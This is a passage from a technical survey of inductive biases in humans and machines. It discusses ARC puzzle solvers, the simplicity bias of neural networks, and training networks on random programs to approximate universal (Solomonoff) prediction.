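Dubey and colleagues measured how much such assumptions help adults in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids hazards, and fetches a key to open a door. They then redrew it to hide one kind of cue at a time without changing the underlying game. One version replaced recognisable items with plain blocks, so nothing looked like a key or a ladder. Another filled the empty space with textures resembling the platforms and ladders,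 so players couldn't see where they could walk or climb. These two changes slowed players by about the same amount. The most drastic changes raised the average completion time from about 2 minutes to over 20.

Hiding the general cues, such as which parts of the screen are objects and whether similar things look alike, hurt players' performance the most. Players can work out what a strange-looking key does by touching it, but only if they can pick it out from the background. The experiment doesn't separate inborn assumptions from learned ones, and some, such as what keys are for, must be learned. It does show that most of a person's speed at a "new" game comes from assumptions shared with the game's designer.

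### Characters as short programs

One way to give a machine such assumptions is to write them into its hypotheses. In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum built a model that represents a handwritten character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the small pen movements that make up each stroke, how the strokes attach to one another and the small irregularities of handwriting. The model learned how common different movements and attachments are from people's drawings of characters in 30 alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it searches for the programs most likely to have drawn it.

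In the main test, a learner saw one image of a new character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, the model 3.3%, and a standard convolutional network 13.5%. The model also drew new examples that human judges could barely distinguish from those drawn by people.

These results were strong evidence for built-in structure in 2015, but by 2017 a neural network that worked from the images alone, with no built-in knowledge of pen strokes, had done better, reducing the error to 1.5%. Knowledge of strokes is also very specific, and doesn't help with tasks such as recognising animals.

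### Distilling a prior into a network

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a neural network the prior of a Bayesian learner without the hand-built hypotheses. They started from a learner by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi, which represents a language as a small program and gives more weight to programs with fewer parts. The neural network was a long short-term memory (LSTM) model, which reads a string one symbol at a time.

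They transferred the bias by meta-learning, or training a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw an artificial language at random from the Bayesian learner's prior.
2. Train a copy of the network on a few strings from that language, then test the copy on other strings.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better.

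After 25,000 rounds, the network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, with scores close to the Bayesian learner's. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which would be too much for the Bayesian learner to process, and it handled some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network. The same method can train a network for universal prediction if it draws random programs instead of languages.

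*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that meta-learning does not install a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data throughout learning, while meta-learning changes only where the network starts. McCoy and Griffiths trained each copy of the network for 6 to 15 passes through its examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, the copies fitted their examples better but did worse on new strings.

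They also tested the language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. The original score considered only the 25 most frequent strings, most of which are short enough to appear in the training data. The network scored perfectly after 1,000 examples, the longest of which had 16 As. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, and stopped too early on longer strings. Training on 100 times as many examples raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, so it can continue to any length.

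The dispute is partly about what counts as an inductive bias. A good starting point combined with short training favours some generalisations over others, so it is an inductive bias in the usual sense. But Well and colleagues are right that the network didn't acquire the bias McCoy and Griffiths meant to give it, and that matters more. "Equal numbers of As and Bs" can be written as a short program, so a learner that had come to prefer short programs should settle on it. Michael Goodale and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They found that meta-learning on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-learning on thousands, apparently because it taught the network a useful mechanism such as a counter.

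### Training on composed tasks

In 2023, Lake and Marco Baroni published a related method aimed at compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who learns the verb "to photobomb" can immediately understand "photobomb twice". Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks lack this ability.

In one study, researchers tested 25 people on an invented language. Some of its words stood for coloured circles, and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. After seeing 14 examples, participants translated new combinations with about 81% accuracy. The researchers also trained a standard transformer on a long series of such problems. The words had new meanings in each problem, so the only useful thing to learn was how to combine them. The transformer got about 82% right. It also learned to make some of the mistakes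 that people make, because the training problems included them.

No component of that transformer was designed for composition, so the experiment is good evidence that training can supply a bias that many researchers thought had to be part of the architecture. But the experimenters wrote their own assumptions about composition into the generator that produced the training problems. The bias also did not extend to outputs longer than those in training, where the network failed, much as McCoy and Griffiths's network did.

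### Puzzles that presuppose core knowledge

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to compare people and machines that start from the same assumptions. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. One rule is to shrink a large shape and give it the colour of the dots scattered around it. The puzzles use no language or facts about the world, and assume only a list of priors close to Spelke's, covering objects, goals, counting, and basic geometry and topology.

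Every ARC puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could approach the test. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes this view, then tries hand-designed models of grids, chosen by minimum description length (MDL).

ARC became the main test of whether human priors have to be built in. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) provides the most interesting evidence for compression. Its neural network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random values, and trains on just the puzzle it has to solve.

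### How CompressARC works

CompressARC feeds random numbers, z, into the network, which outputs a probability for each colour in every cell of every grid, including the missing answer. Training adjusts both the network and the distribution of z to minimise

bits needed to specify z + log loss on the known cells

MDL minimises this kind of total. The cells of the missing answer don't count towards the loss, and CompressARC fills them with whatever the network outputs, on the theory that the shortest description of the known grids will extend to the right answer.

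One puzzle shows a grid of boxes in which the colour of each outer box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps of training, the network had copied only the dividing lines. After 350, it coloured the outer boxes correctly. By the end, nearly all the information left in z described the positions of the dividing lines and the colour for each direction, which is roughly how a person would state the rule.

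CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each. An ordinary image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%.

CompressARC's total description length leaves out the network's own parameters, so the method is not Solomonoff induction on a small scale. Eight grids of the largest size, 30 × 30 cells with ten colours, take only about 24,000 bits to write out cell by cell. The network's parameters would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each, so including them would make CompressARC's description longer than the puzzle itself.

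The architecture seems to stop the network from simply memorising the grids in its parameters. It treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples alike, so the parameters alone can't single out red or the left side. Such details have to come through z, where encoding them takes bits. Liao and Gu also designed special layers for operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the public training puzzles to decide what to include. They describe the architecture as heavily engineered. CompressARC can learn from a single puzzle because its designers built in what they had learned from hundreds of others. It fails on puzzles that need operations its layers don't cover, such as extending a pattern a long way.

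### The puzzles in late 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but makes the rules more complicated. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

Large pretrained models have now largely beaten all three. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI in December 2024. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported a winning score of 24% in the ARC-AGI-2 competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

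Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the two models' scores in May 2026 as 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the notes-only comparison with 81.2%. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that some of the earlier failures came from poor memory rather than missing priors. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings, as its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes.

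Solvers with less data have improved too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the published puzzles in an hour and a half. AlexNot, the solver Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for programs that compress the puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. Frieder's entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), has a pretrained language model write programs and test them on the examples.

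| System | Source of its bias | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Hand-designed network, one puzzle | 20% | about 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | Published puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors and search | not given | 13% |
| Frieder's agents | Pretrained language model | not given | 87% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between the last row and the others is far too large for the difference in puzzles to explain.

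### Built in or learned

These results show that a machine can solve puzzles that depend on objects, counting or goals without an engineer building those concepts in. ARC Prize found that Astra, while playing its games, wrote itself compact symbolic notes on where things were and what each control did. The notes were similar in form to the models that Lake and his colleagues built by hand in 2015, but a general-purpose network wrote them for games it hadn't seen before.

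The results don't show that a machine can acquire these priors without human help. Pretrained models learn from text and pictures made by people, who routinely describe the world in terms of objects, numbers and intentions, so human core knowledge reaches the models through their data. Some of the help is more direct. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their knowledge covers a subject, and ARC itself had become a well-covered subject by then. While checking Gemini 3 in 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation noticed that the model used ARC's standard numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

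Training from scratch on the puzzles alone avoids most of this, and Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. But people designed the training puzzles to illustrate the same few priors, so a network that starts without those priors learns them from examples made to teach them. Vakde chose ARC partly because, by his account, every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training set.

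By the earlier break-even calculation, hand-built priors do better than learned ones when the data amount to a single puzzle, but worse when there is internet-scale data to learn from. The two can also complement each other. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural network that had won in 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, and AlexNot's part took under five minutes for all 240 puzzles.

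## The preference of neural networks for simple functions

A neural network trained from scratch also has a prior, but an implicit one. Its parameters start at random values, and training adjusts them until the network fits its examples. A large network can fit the same examples with an enormous number of different functions, most of which give useless answers on new inputs. Since trained networks usually give good answers, something must favour the useful functions. A leading proposal is that networks favour simple functions, much as the universal prior does.

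The proposal combines three claims. There is strong evidence that networks have a bias towards simplicity, fairly good evidence that this bias explains why they generalise, and weak evidence that it is close to the universal prior.

### Fitting random labels

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The network learned to reproduce the label of every training image, both with the true labels and with random ones, which it could only memorise. When trained on the true labels, it also did well on new images, even without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting.

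A network that can fit random labels has a very high capacity, so low capacity can't explain its success. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why networks with so many parameters don't overfit.

### Measuring a network's prior

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the prior of a small network by sampling. They studied functions that take seven bits and return one, like Feldman's rules for amoebas but with more features. Each function is a table of 128 outputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

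Their network had ten layers of 40 neurons. They gave it random parameters, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The prior probability of a function is the chance of getting it this way:

P(f) = probability that the network computes f when its parameters are random

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers used Lempel–Ziv complexity instead, which is related to the method behind ZIP files. It treats the 128 outputs as one string and roughly counts how often a new phrase appears. A function that copies one of its inputs can have the table 00110011…, which scores low because it repeats.

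Simple functions turned out to be far more probable than complicated ones. The probabilities stayed below a ceiling that falls exponentially with complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b), approximately

K̃ stands in for K, and the constants a and b are the same for every function. Other measures gave similar results, including the number of operations in a logical formula for the function. The first claim therefore doesn't depend on one compression program, at least for small functions of this kind.

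### What happens when the bias is weaker

Mingard and colleagues tested whether the bias towards simplicity causes good generalisation by changing the bias's strength while keeping the set of functions the network could represent the same. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve. When that curve is tanh, the bias weakens as the random weights become more spread out, so they compared weights with a standard deviation of 1 to weights with a standard deviation of 8.

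Both versions of the network were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The network with the stronger bias towards simple functions generalised much better when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated. In a related test with 100 training inputs, 10,000 samples from the strongly biased network included no solution with a complexity above about 70, while the other network produced none below that.

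Even the weaker bias, at a standard deviation of 8, made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and simple and complicated functions have similar total probabilities. But if each extra bit multiplies the probability by 2^(−0.9), or about 0.54, functions that are 100 bits more complicated have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much total probability. A network with this prior will usually fit the data with a function that is far too complicated.

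Mingard and colleagues also tested whether the prior could predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, it fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by this likelihood, averaged over the most accurate functions at that level. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that 1,000 trained networks found. Gradient descent, the usual training method, therefore found functions roughly as often as random sampling would have, given the same data.

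Networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also generalised worse when their initial weights were more spread out. However, these networks were too large for the full Bayesian calculation, and the spread of the weights may affect training in other ways.

This is good evidence for the second claim. The bias helps explain why a network with many parameters generalises at all, but not why one network does better than another. For example, changing the number of examples per training step can alter accuracy by up to 5%. Mingard and colleagues think that recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds to the initial one.

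An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), shows that a neural network can lack the bias toward simple functions. As width, depth and the spread of the weights all grow without limit, a tanh network's prior becomes uniform over all functions. The network then learns nothing about new inputs, like the learner in the no-free-lunch examples.

### Simple data

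A bias towards simple functions helps only if the functions to be learned are simple. Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi, Keefer Rowan and Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2024 that real data tends to have low complexity, that neural networks are biased towards low complexity too, and that this match explains why one kind of model can work in many subjects. They found the bias in language models with random parameters as well as in trained ones, so it doesn't come only from the training text.

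Other measurements support their view of data. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but by one estimate the images vary in only about 15 independent ways. For CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers, the estimate is about 35.

Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why anyone should expect it to stay low. Pointing to past success can't answer the second question, because their counting argument also applies to sequences of past problems. This seems right about justification, but Goldblum and his co-authors could still be correct about why networks have worked so far, since explaining a success doesn't require proving that it will continue.

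### Why random parameters give simple functions

One explanation is that a simple function leaves many of a network's parameters free to vary. Suppose each parameter can be −1, 0 or 1, and a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is 0, the neuron has no effect, so all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 settings of its incoming weights give the same function. A function that needs this neuron may require one exact setting of all eleven. Functions that need few neurons therefore occupy a much larger share of the possible settings. Short programs gain prior probability in the same way when we pad them to a fixed length with irrelevant bits.

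In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) assume that a narrow "teacher" network, one with few neurons per layer, generates the correct labels. They prove that if we draw random parameters for a much wider network until it fits all the training examples, the resulting function will typically generalise well. This is because functions that narrow networks can compute take up so much of the wide network's parameter space.

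The theorem is about random search, which is far too slow for training large networks. Its relevance to gradient descent depends on experiments such as those of Mingard and colleagues, in which the two methods found similar functions. Narrow networks also differ from short programs. A narrow network can imitate a small circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logical operations, but a short program can repeat an instruction a million times, and a circuit that does the same work may have to be huge. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias extends to all short programs.

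### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often add a bias through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Weight decay usually improves generalisation. In some experiments that used it, a network memorised its training examples and began to generalise much later, without any new data.

Arthur Jacot's theorem connects small weights to small circuits in residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) summarises the result: the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function sets upper and lower limits on the smallest weights with which such a network can approximate it. The theorem uses a particular measure of the weights' total size and requires further assumptions. Ebtekar and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether practical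 training methods minimise that measure.

Musat proves a similar result for programs. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and gain memory at each step, so they can carry out any computation. Their weights must be whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size. If the total size of the weights is the sum of their squares, then for functions of ever greater complexity

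smallest total size of weights that compute f ÷ δ² ≈ K(f) ÷ log₂ K(f)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. Because the step is fixed, every non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the total, so the total can be small only if few weights are non-zero.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network by listing its n non-zero weights. Recording each weight's position takes about log₂ n bits, so the whole list takes about n log₂ n bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, with each non-zero weight again accounting for about log₂ n bits.

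The formula describes a limit that networks may approach slowly. For a million-bit program, it gives about 50,000 non-zero weights if each has size δ. The construction in the proof uses about 375,000 to store the program, because terms that vanish in the limit are still large at this size.

The theorem implies that a well-chosen penalty on weights can have much the same effect as a prior of 2^(−K). The network with the lowest total of log loss and penalty gives a description of the data that is proportionally almost as short as that of the best single hypothesis under the prior. Choosing a single network resembles the minimum description length principle more than Solomonoff induction, which averages over all hypotheses. Musat doesn't show that gradient descent finds the network with the lowest total.

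The random sampling results for small networks don't carry over easily to networks that can run any program. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of getting a network with small total weight shrinks to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all the networks never produce any output. It is an open question whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs.

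### How close the bias is to universal

Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between their networks and Solomonoff induction, since both keep every hypothesis and strongly prefer simple ones. Sterkenburg finds their measurements interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating the network's prior as an approximation of "the" universal prior. A match with Lempel–Ziv compression shows that the network has one particular bias, which suits some data and not others. Lempel–Ziv finds repeated phrases but misses many other patterns. It cannot compress the binary digits of π, for example, although a short program can print them. Sterkenburg concedes that other measures gave similar results, but this only extends the match to a family of compression methods. As he argues elsewhere, any prior fits some measure of description length.

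The experiments give another reason for doubt. Under the universal prior, a short program guarantees a function a substantial weight. The formula for random networks gives only an upper bound, so complicated functions must be improbable but simple ones can be improbable too. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function of five input bits that returns 1 when the last two match. This is the same kind of rule as "large and dark, or small and light", which people found the second easiest of Shepard's six types. The function never appeared in 100 million random samples, so its probability is very likely below 3 in 100 million, or about 2⁻²⁵. In effect, the network's prior gives this rule a code length of at least 25 bits, compared with 32 bits for listing all 32 outputs.

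Such functions have little total probability in the network's prior, so they hardly affect the overall trend, but a universal prior would have to give them significant weight. Another difficult case is parity, the function that determines whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. A very short program can compute it, yet Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks can do worse than chance on it.

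Different architectures also learn different patterns easily. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained several kinds of network on artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. Transformers completed strings with an even number of a's only 39% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance, though results varied widely between runs. LSTMs reached 93%. Transformers did best on more complex languages, such as those with nested brackets. A short program can describe any of these languages, so program length alone doesn't explain the differences.

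Ebtekar and colleagues partly answer Sterkenburg by measuring simplicity relative to the information available to the learner. For an untrained network, that information might consist of common computing operations. They expect a good general learner to approach universal induction relative to that information as its size and computing time grow. Memory, loops and written reasoning steps would help, since they make networks more like universal machines.

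This reply explains how a network could have a nearly universal bias without matching K in one special language. It doesn't show that actual networks have such a bias, and a match with Lempel–Ziv isn't enough to establish it. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and propose testing how close to universal successful architectures are before training.

No computable network could pass the strictest version of that test, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor. A more reasonable test is whether a network gives substantial weight to every function that has a short, fast program. The small random networks fail this test because they give too little weight to the function that checks whether two inputs match, although they might still learn it from enough training examples.

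## Training networks to approximate universal prediction

Small random networks give too little weight to some simple functions, but training can change a network's prior. An engineer who generates the training data can choose which patterns it contains and how often they appear. If random programs generate the data, the trained network's predictions should be close to those of the universal prior M.

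### How training data become a prior

Suppose a network trains on 1,600 unlabeled records of coin tosses, half from a fair coin and half from a two-headed one. All 800 records from the two-headed coin begin with three heads, and so do about 100 of those from the fair coin. Of these 900 records, about 850 continue with a fourth head. After three heads, the network therefore minimizes its average log loss by giving another head a probability of 850/900, or 17/18. The Bayesian learner who began with a weight of 1/2 on each coin reached the same answer, but the network can do so by matching the frequencies in the data, without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

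Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the general rule. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random, then

expected log loss of the network = expected log loss of the mixture + η

Each source's weight in the mixture is its share of the training sequences. The excess η is never negative, and is zero only if the network and the mixture make the same predictions after every history that can occur. Minimising log loss therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian mixture whose prior is the training distribution.

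The network's parameters stay fixed after training. It adapts to a new source only by reading more symbols from it, which researchers call in-context learning. By contrast, McCoy and Griffiths distilled a human-like prior into a network that needed further training on each new language.

A network may be too small to match the target the rule gives, or training may not find the right parameters. The rule gives no target for histories that never occur in training.

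### Random programs as training data

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to the universal prior. Although M is incomputable, drawing samples from it takes only a universal machine and random bits. Programs can be arbitrarily long, run forever or print forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited program length, running time and output length. As these limits rise, the resulting probabilities approach those under M from below. The time limit excludes slow programs entirely, whereas a speed prior only gives them less weight.

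Grau-Moya and colleagues built their programs from seven basic instructions, which move along a tape, change the value there, jump to another instruction or print. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Most random programs do little of interest, but drawing instructions with unequal probabilities increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. They proved that, under mild conditions, sampling this way still gives the universal prior of some machine. Sterkenburg had found a similar result for biased coins.

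*Learning Universal Predictors* compares transformers, LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks and two designs with extra memory, each in three sizes. One test used sources in which a tree of recent symbols determines the probabilities for the next symbol. Context tree weighting is the ideal predictor for these sources. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came very close. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a Bayesian mixture over a very large set of sources.

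The evidence for random programs is weaker because nobody can compute the ideal predictor for them. As a substitute, the researchers removed obviously redundant instructions from the program that generated each sequence, then calculated the log loss that the resulting program's prior probability guarantees. All the networks had a lower loss than this, and larger networks had the lowest. But the standard is loose, since a much shorter program might print the same sequence.

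Some of what the networks learned from random programs carried over to other tasks. LSTMs transferred best to the tree sources, and Transformers to a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the Transformers' gain in accuracy was small.

The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs performed best. An ideal mixture would not fail at this length, because a longer sequence provides more evidence about the source.

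### Structure from random noise

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) generates training data with random neural networks instead of random programs. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, but passing it through an LSTM with random parameters makes the output partly predictable. Computation can't add information to the noise, but it can replace some of the randomness with structure. Each string passes through a different LSTM, so the common characters differ from string to string. A model trained on many strings can still learn that characters common at the start of a string tend to stay common, which is also true of most real data.

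The output can also pass through further random LSTMs. Bloem proves that, under suitable assumptions, n + 2 passes produce a distribution that dominates the output of a universal machine run for n steps. The proof relies on the small chance that a random LSTM happens to carry out one step of the machine. This chance is multiplied in once for every step, so the guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. Even if the chance were 1 in 1,000, which is presumably much too high, each step would add about 10 bits to the bound on regret, and a program of 100 steps would add about 1,000 bits.

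Bloem trained transformers only on such data and then tested them on six simple datasets without further training. The transformers beat random guessing on all six, and larger models did better. On some datasets they also beat a Markov model, which predicts each character by counting what followed the same few characters earlier in the text. On some others the Markov model predicted better, although Bloem had designed those datasets to have a better solution. Models first trained on such data also learned faster and generalised better when Bloem later trained them on real data.

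### Self-play pretraining

In both experiments, the source of training data stayed the same however much the network had learned. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let it adapt. Their system consists of two transformers, a generator that writes programs and a learner that predicts the programs' output. Both start from random parameters, and each round has three steps:

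1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds some from earlier rounds, along with altered versions of the most successful ones.
2. A universal machine runs each program, which can also read random bits, and produces a string of bytes.
3. The learner trains on these strings, while the generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the best ones.

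Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would fail, because the generator could simply add random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead calculate how training on a program's output would change the learner's parameters. They compare this direction with the one in which the parameters have moved since the halfway point of training so far:

reward = |direction of change from this output · direction of recent learning|

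The dot stands for a product that is large when the two directions line up, after scaling each parameter by the optimiser's current step size. If the learner already predicts an output well, training on it changes almost nothing, so the reward is near zero. Random bytes change the learner, but in directions unrelated to what it has been learning. The highest rewards should go to programs that extend patterns the learner has begun to master. The researchers chose this reward after trying several at small scale.

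A penalty also pulls the generator towards short programs. It grows as the generator departs from a fixed prior in which all 19 possible tokens are equally likely at each point, so that each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less probable. If rewards were fixed, reward minus penalty would be highest when

probability of program x ∝ 19^(−length of x) × e^(reward of x/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A program with one more instruction needs about 2.9β more reward to be equally probable. The generator therefore learns a version of the universal prior that gives extra weight to useful programs.

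The researchers tested the learner "zero-shot", meaning without training it on any of the test data. Its loss fell steadily as they spent more computing power C on self-play, following the curve

loss = floor + A × C^(−b)

The exponent b measures how fast the loss approaches its floor. For text, b is 0.123, so ten times the computing power removes about 25% of the loss above the floor.

| Data | b with self-play | b with training on similar real data |
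|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066–0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Speech | 0.141–0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

Networks with similar exponents can still make different predictions, because their floors differ. Self-play can teach a network that sequences repeat or nest, but not how English words are spelled. Cowsik and colleagues accept that facts about a particular world have to come from that world, and that a network without them has a higher floor.

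A learner trained on programs drawn from the fixed prior improved far more slowly than the self-play learner, although both could see the output of any program in the same language. Among 164 million programs drawn from that prior, the researchers found arithmetic sequences but no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic ones. The self-play generator had written programs for all of these by round 512. The self-play learner could also work out tasks from examples in its context, such as reversing a string, while the other learner showed little sign of this.

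Training with the fixed prior was slower because most of the training budget went to programs that taught the learner little. The prior didn't exclude any programs, since both program distributions give every program some probability. A third learner, trained on text from random grammars, did better than the self-play learner on text and code but worse on images, music and speech, as one would expect from a narrower prior suited to language.

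"Zero data" describes only the training itself, which used no natural data. Cowsik and colleagues did use the loss on web text and DNA to choose learning rates, the batch size and β. They tuned the fixed-prior learner the same way, so the comparison between the two is fair. The results on images and speech are a cleaner test than those on text, because the tuning used neither images nor speech.

All the models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Self-play also gave a head start on real data, as Bloem's random networks had. A model that began with self-play converged after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million for one that didn't, though this doesn't count the computation spent on self-play. Much of its lead in accuracy had disappeared by the end of training.

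### Small average errors and large rare ones

A trained network never matches the ideal mixture exactly, so η is always above zero. Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives. For a source of complexity K, the ideal universal mixture has a total squared error of order K over the whole infinite sequence. They prove that for a network within η bits of the mixture, the limit is of order

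K + η × 2^K

They also prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor within η bits has an error this large. But the excess error, averaged over all sources by their prior weights, is at most η × ln 2.

If η is 0.01 and we ignore constant factors, the approximation can add 0.01 × 2¹⁰, or about 10, to the error for a source with K = 10, which roughly doubles the ideal error. For a source with K = 30, it can add 0.01 × 2³⁰, or about 10.7 million, to an ideal error of about 30. The average error hardly changes, because the K = 30 source has a weight of about one in a billion and so contributes only about 0.01 to it.

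The proof of the large error uses a source that always prints the same sequence, and an opening stretch of that sequence whose probability q under the mixture is only about 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor copies the mixture's predictions, except that after this opening it gives each of the next N symbols of the sequence a probability of 1/2. Each change adds at most one bit of expected log loss when the opening occurs, so the total expected increase is at most qN, and N can be as large as η/q without exceeding the limit η. But if the sequence does come from that source, the opening is certain to occur, and each of the N predictions adds 1/2 to the squared error. With K = 30 and η = 0.01, the predictor can be reduced to guessing for about 10.7 million symbols.

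A real network's errors are probably less concentrated on one source, but training does little to correct those on rare sources. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 64 million sequences, so a source with a weight of 2⁻³⁰ would have had only about a 6% chance of appearing even once.

The choice of reference machine also matters more for an approximation than for an exact universal predictor. Two exact universal predictors whose machines have c-bit translators differ by at most c bits of total log loss. But if a network trains on one machine's prior and then predicts sources drawn from the other's, Li and Teng's limit on its average excess error grows like c + 4^c × η. With η at 0.01, this expression is about 10,500 for a 10-bit translator, and for a 100-bit translator it is too large for the limit to be useful.

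Engineers can limit the error on a group of rare sources by giving the group a larger share of the training data. If the share is λ, the group's average excess error is at most of order log₂(1/λ) + η/λ. For a share of 1% and η = 0.01, this expression is about 7.6, however rare the group was under the original prior.

An agent's predictions can also be less accurate when it takes actions that were rare in training. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that the error can grow to order κ × η × 2^K, where κ measures how much more often a situation occurs for the agent than in the training data. If κ is 100, the extra error of about 10 for a source with K = 10 can grow to about 1,000. Planning makes this worse because an agent that seeks the highest predicted reward tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates.

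### The work done by choosing the data

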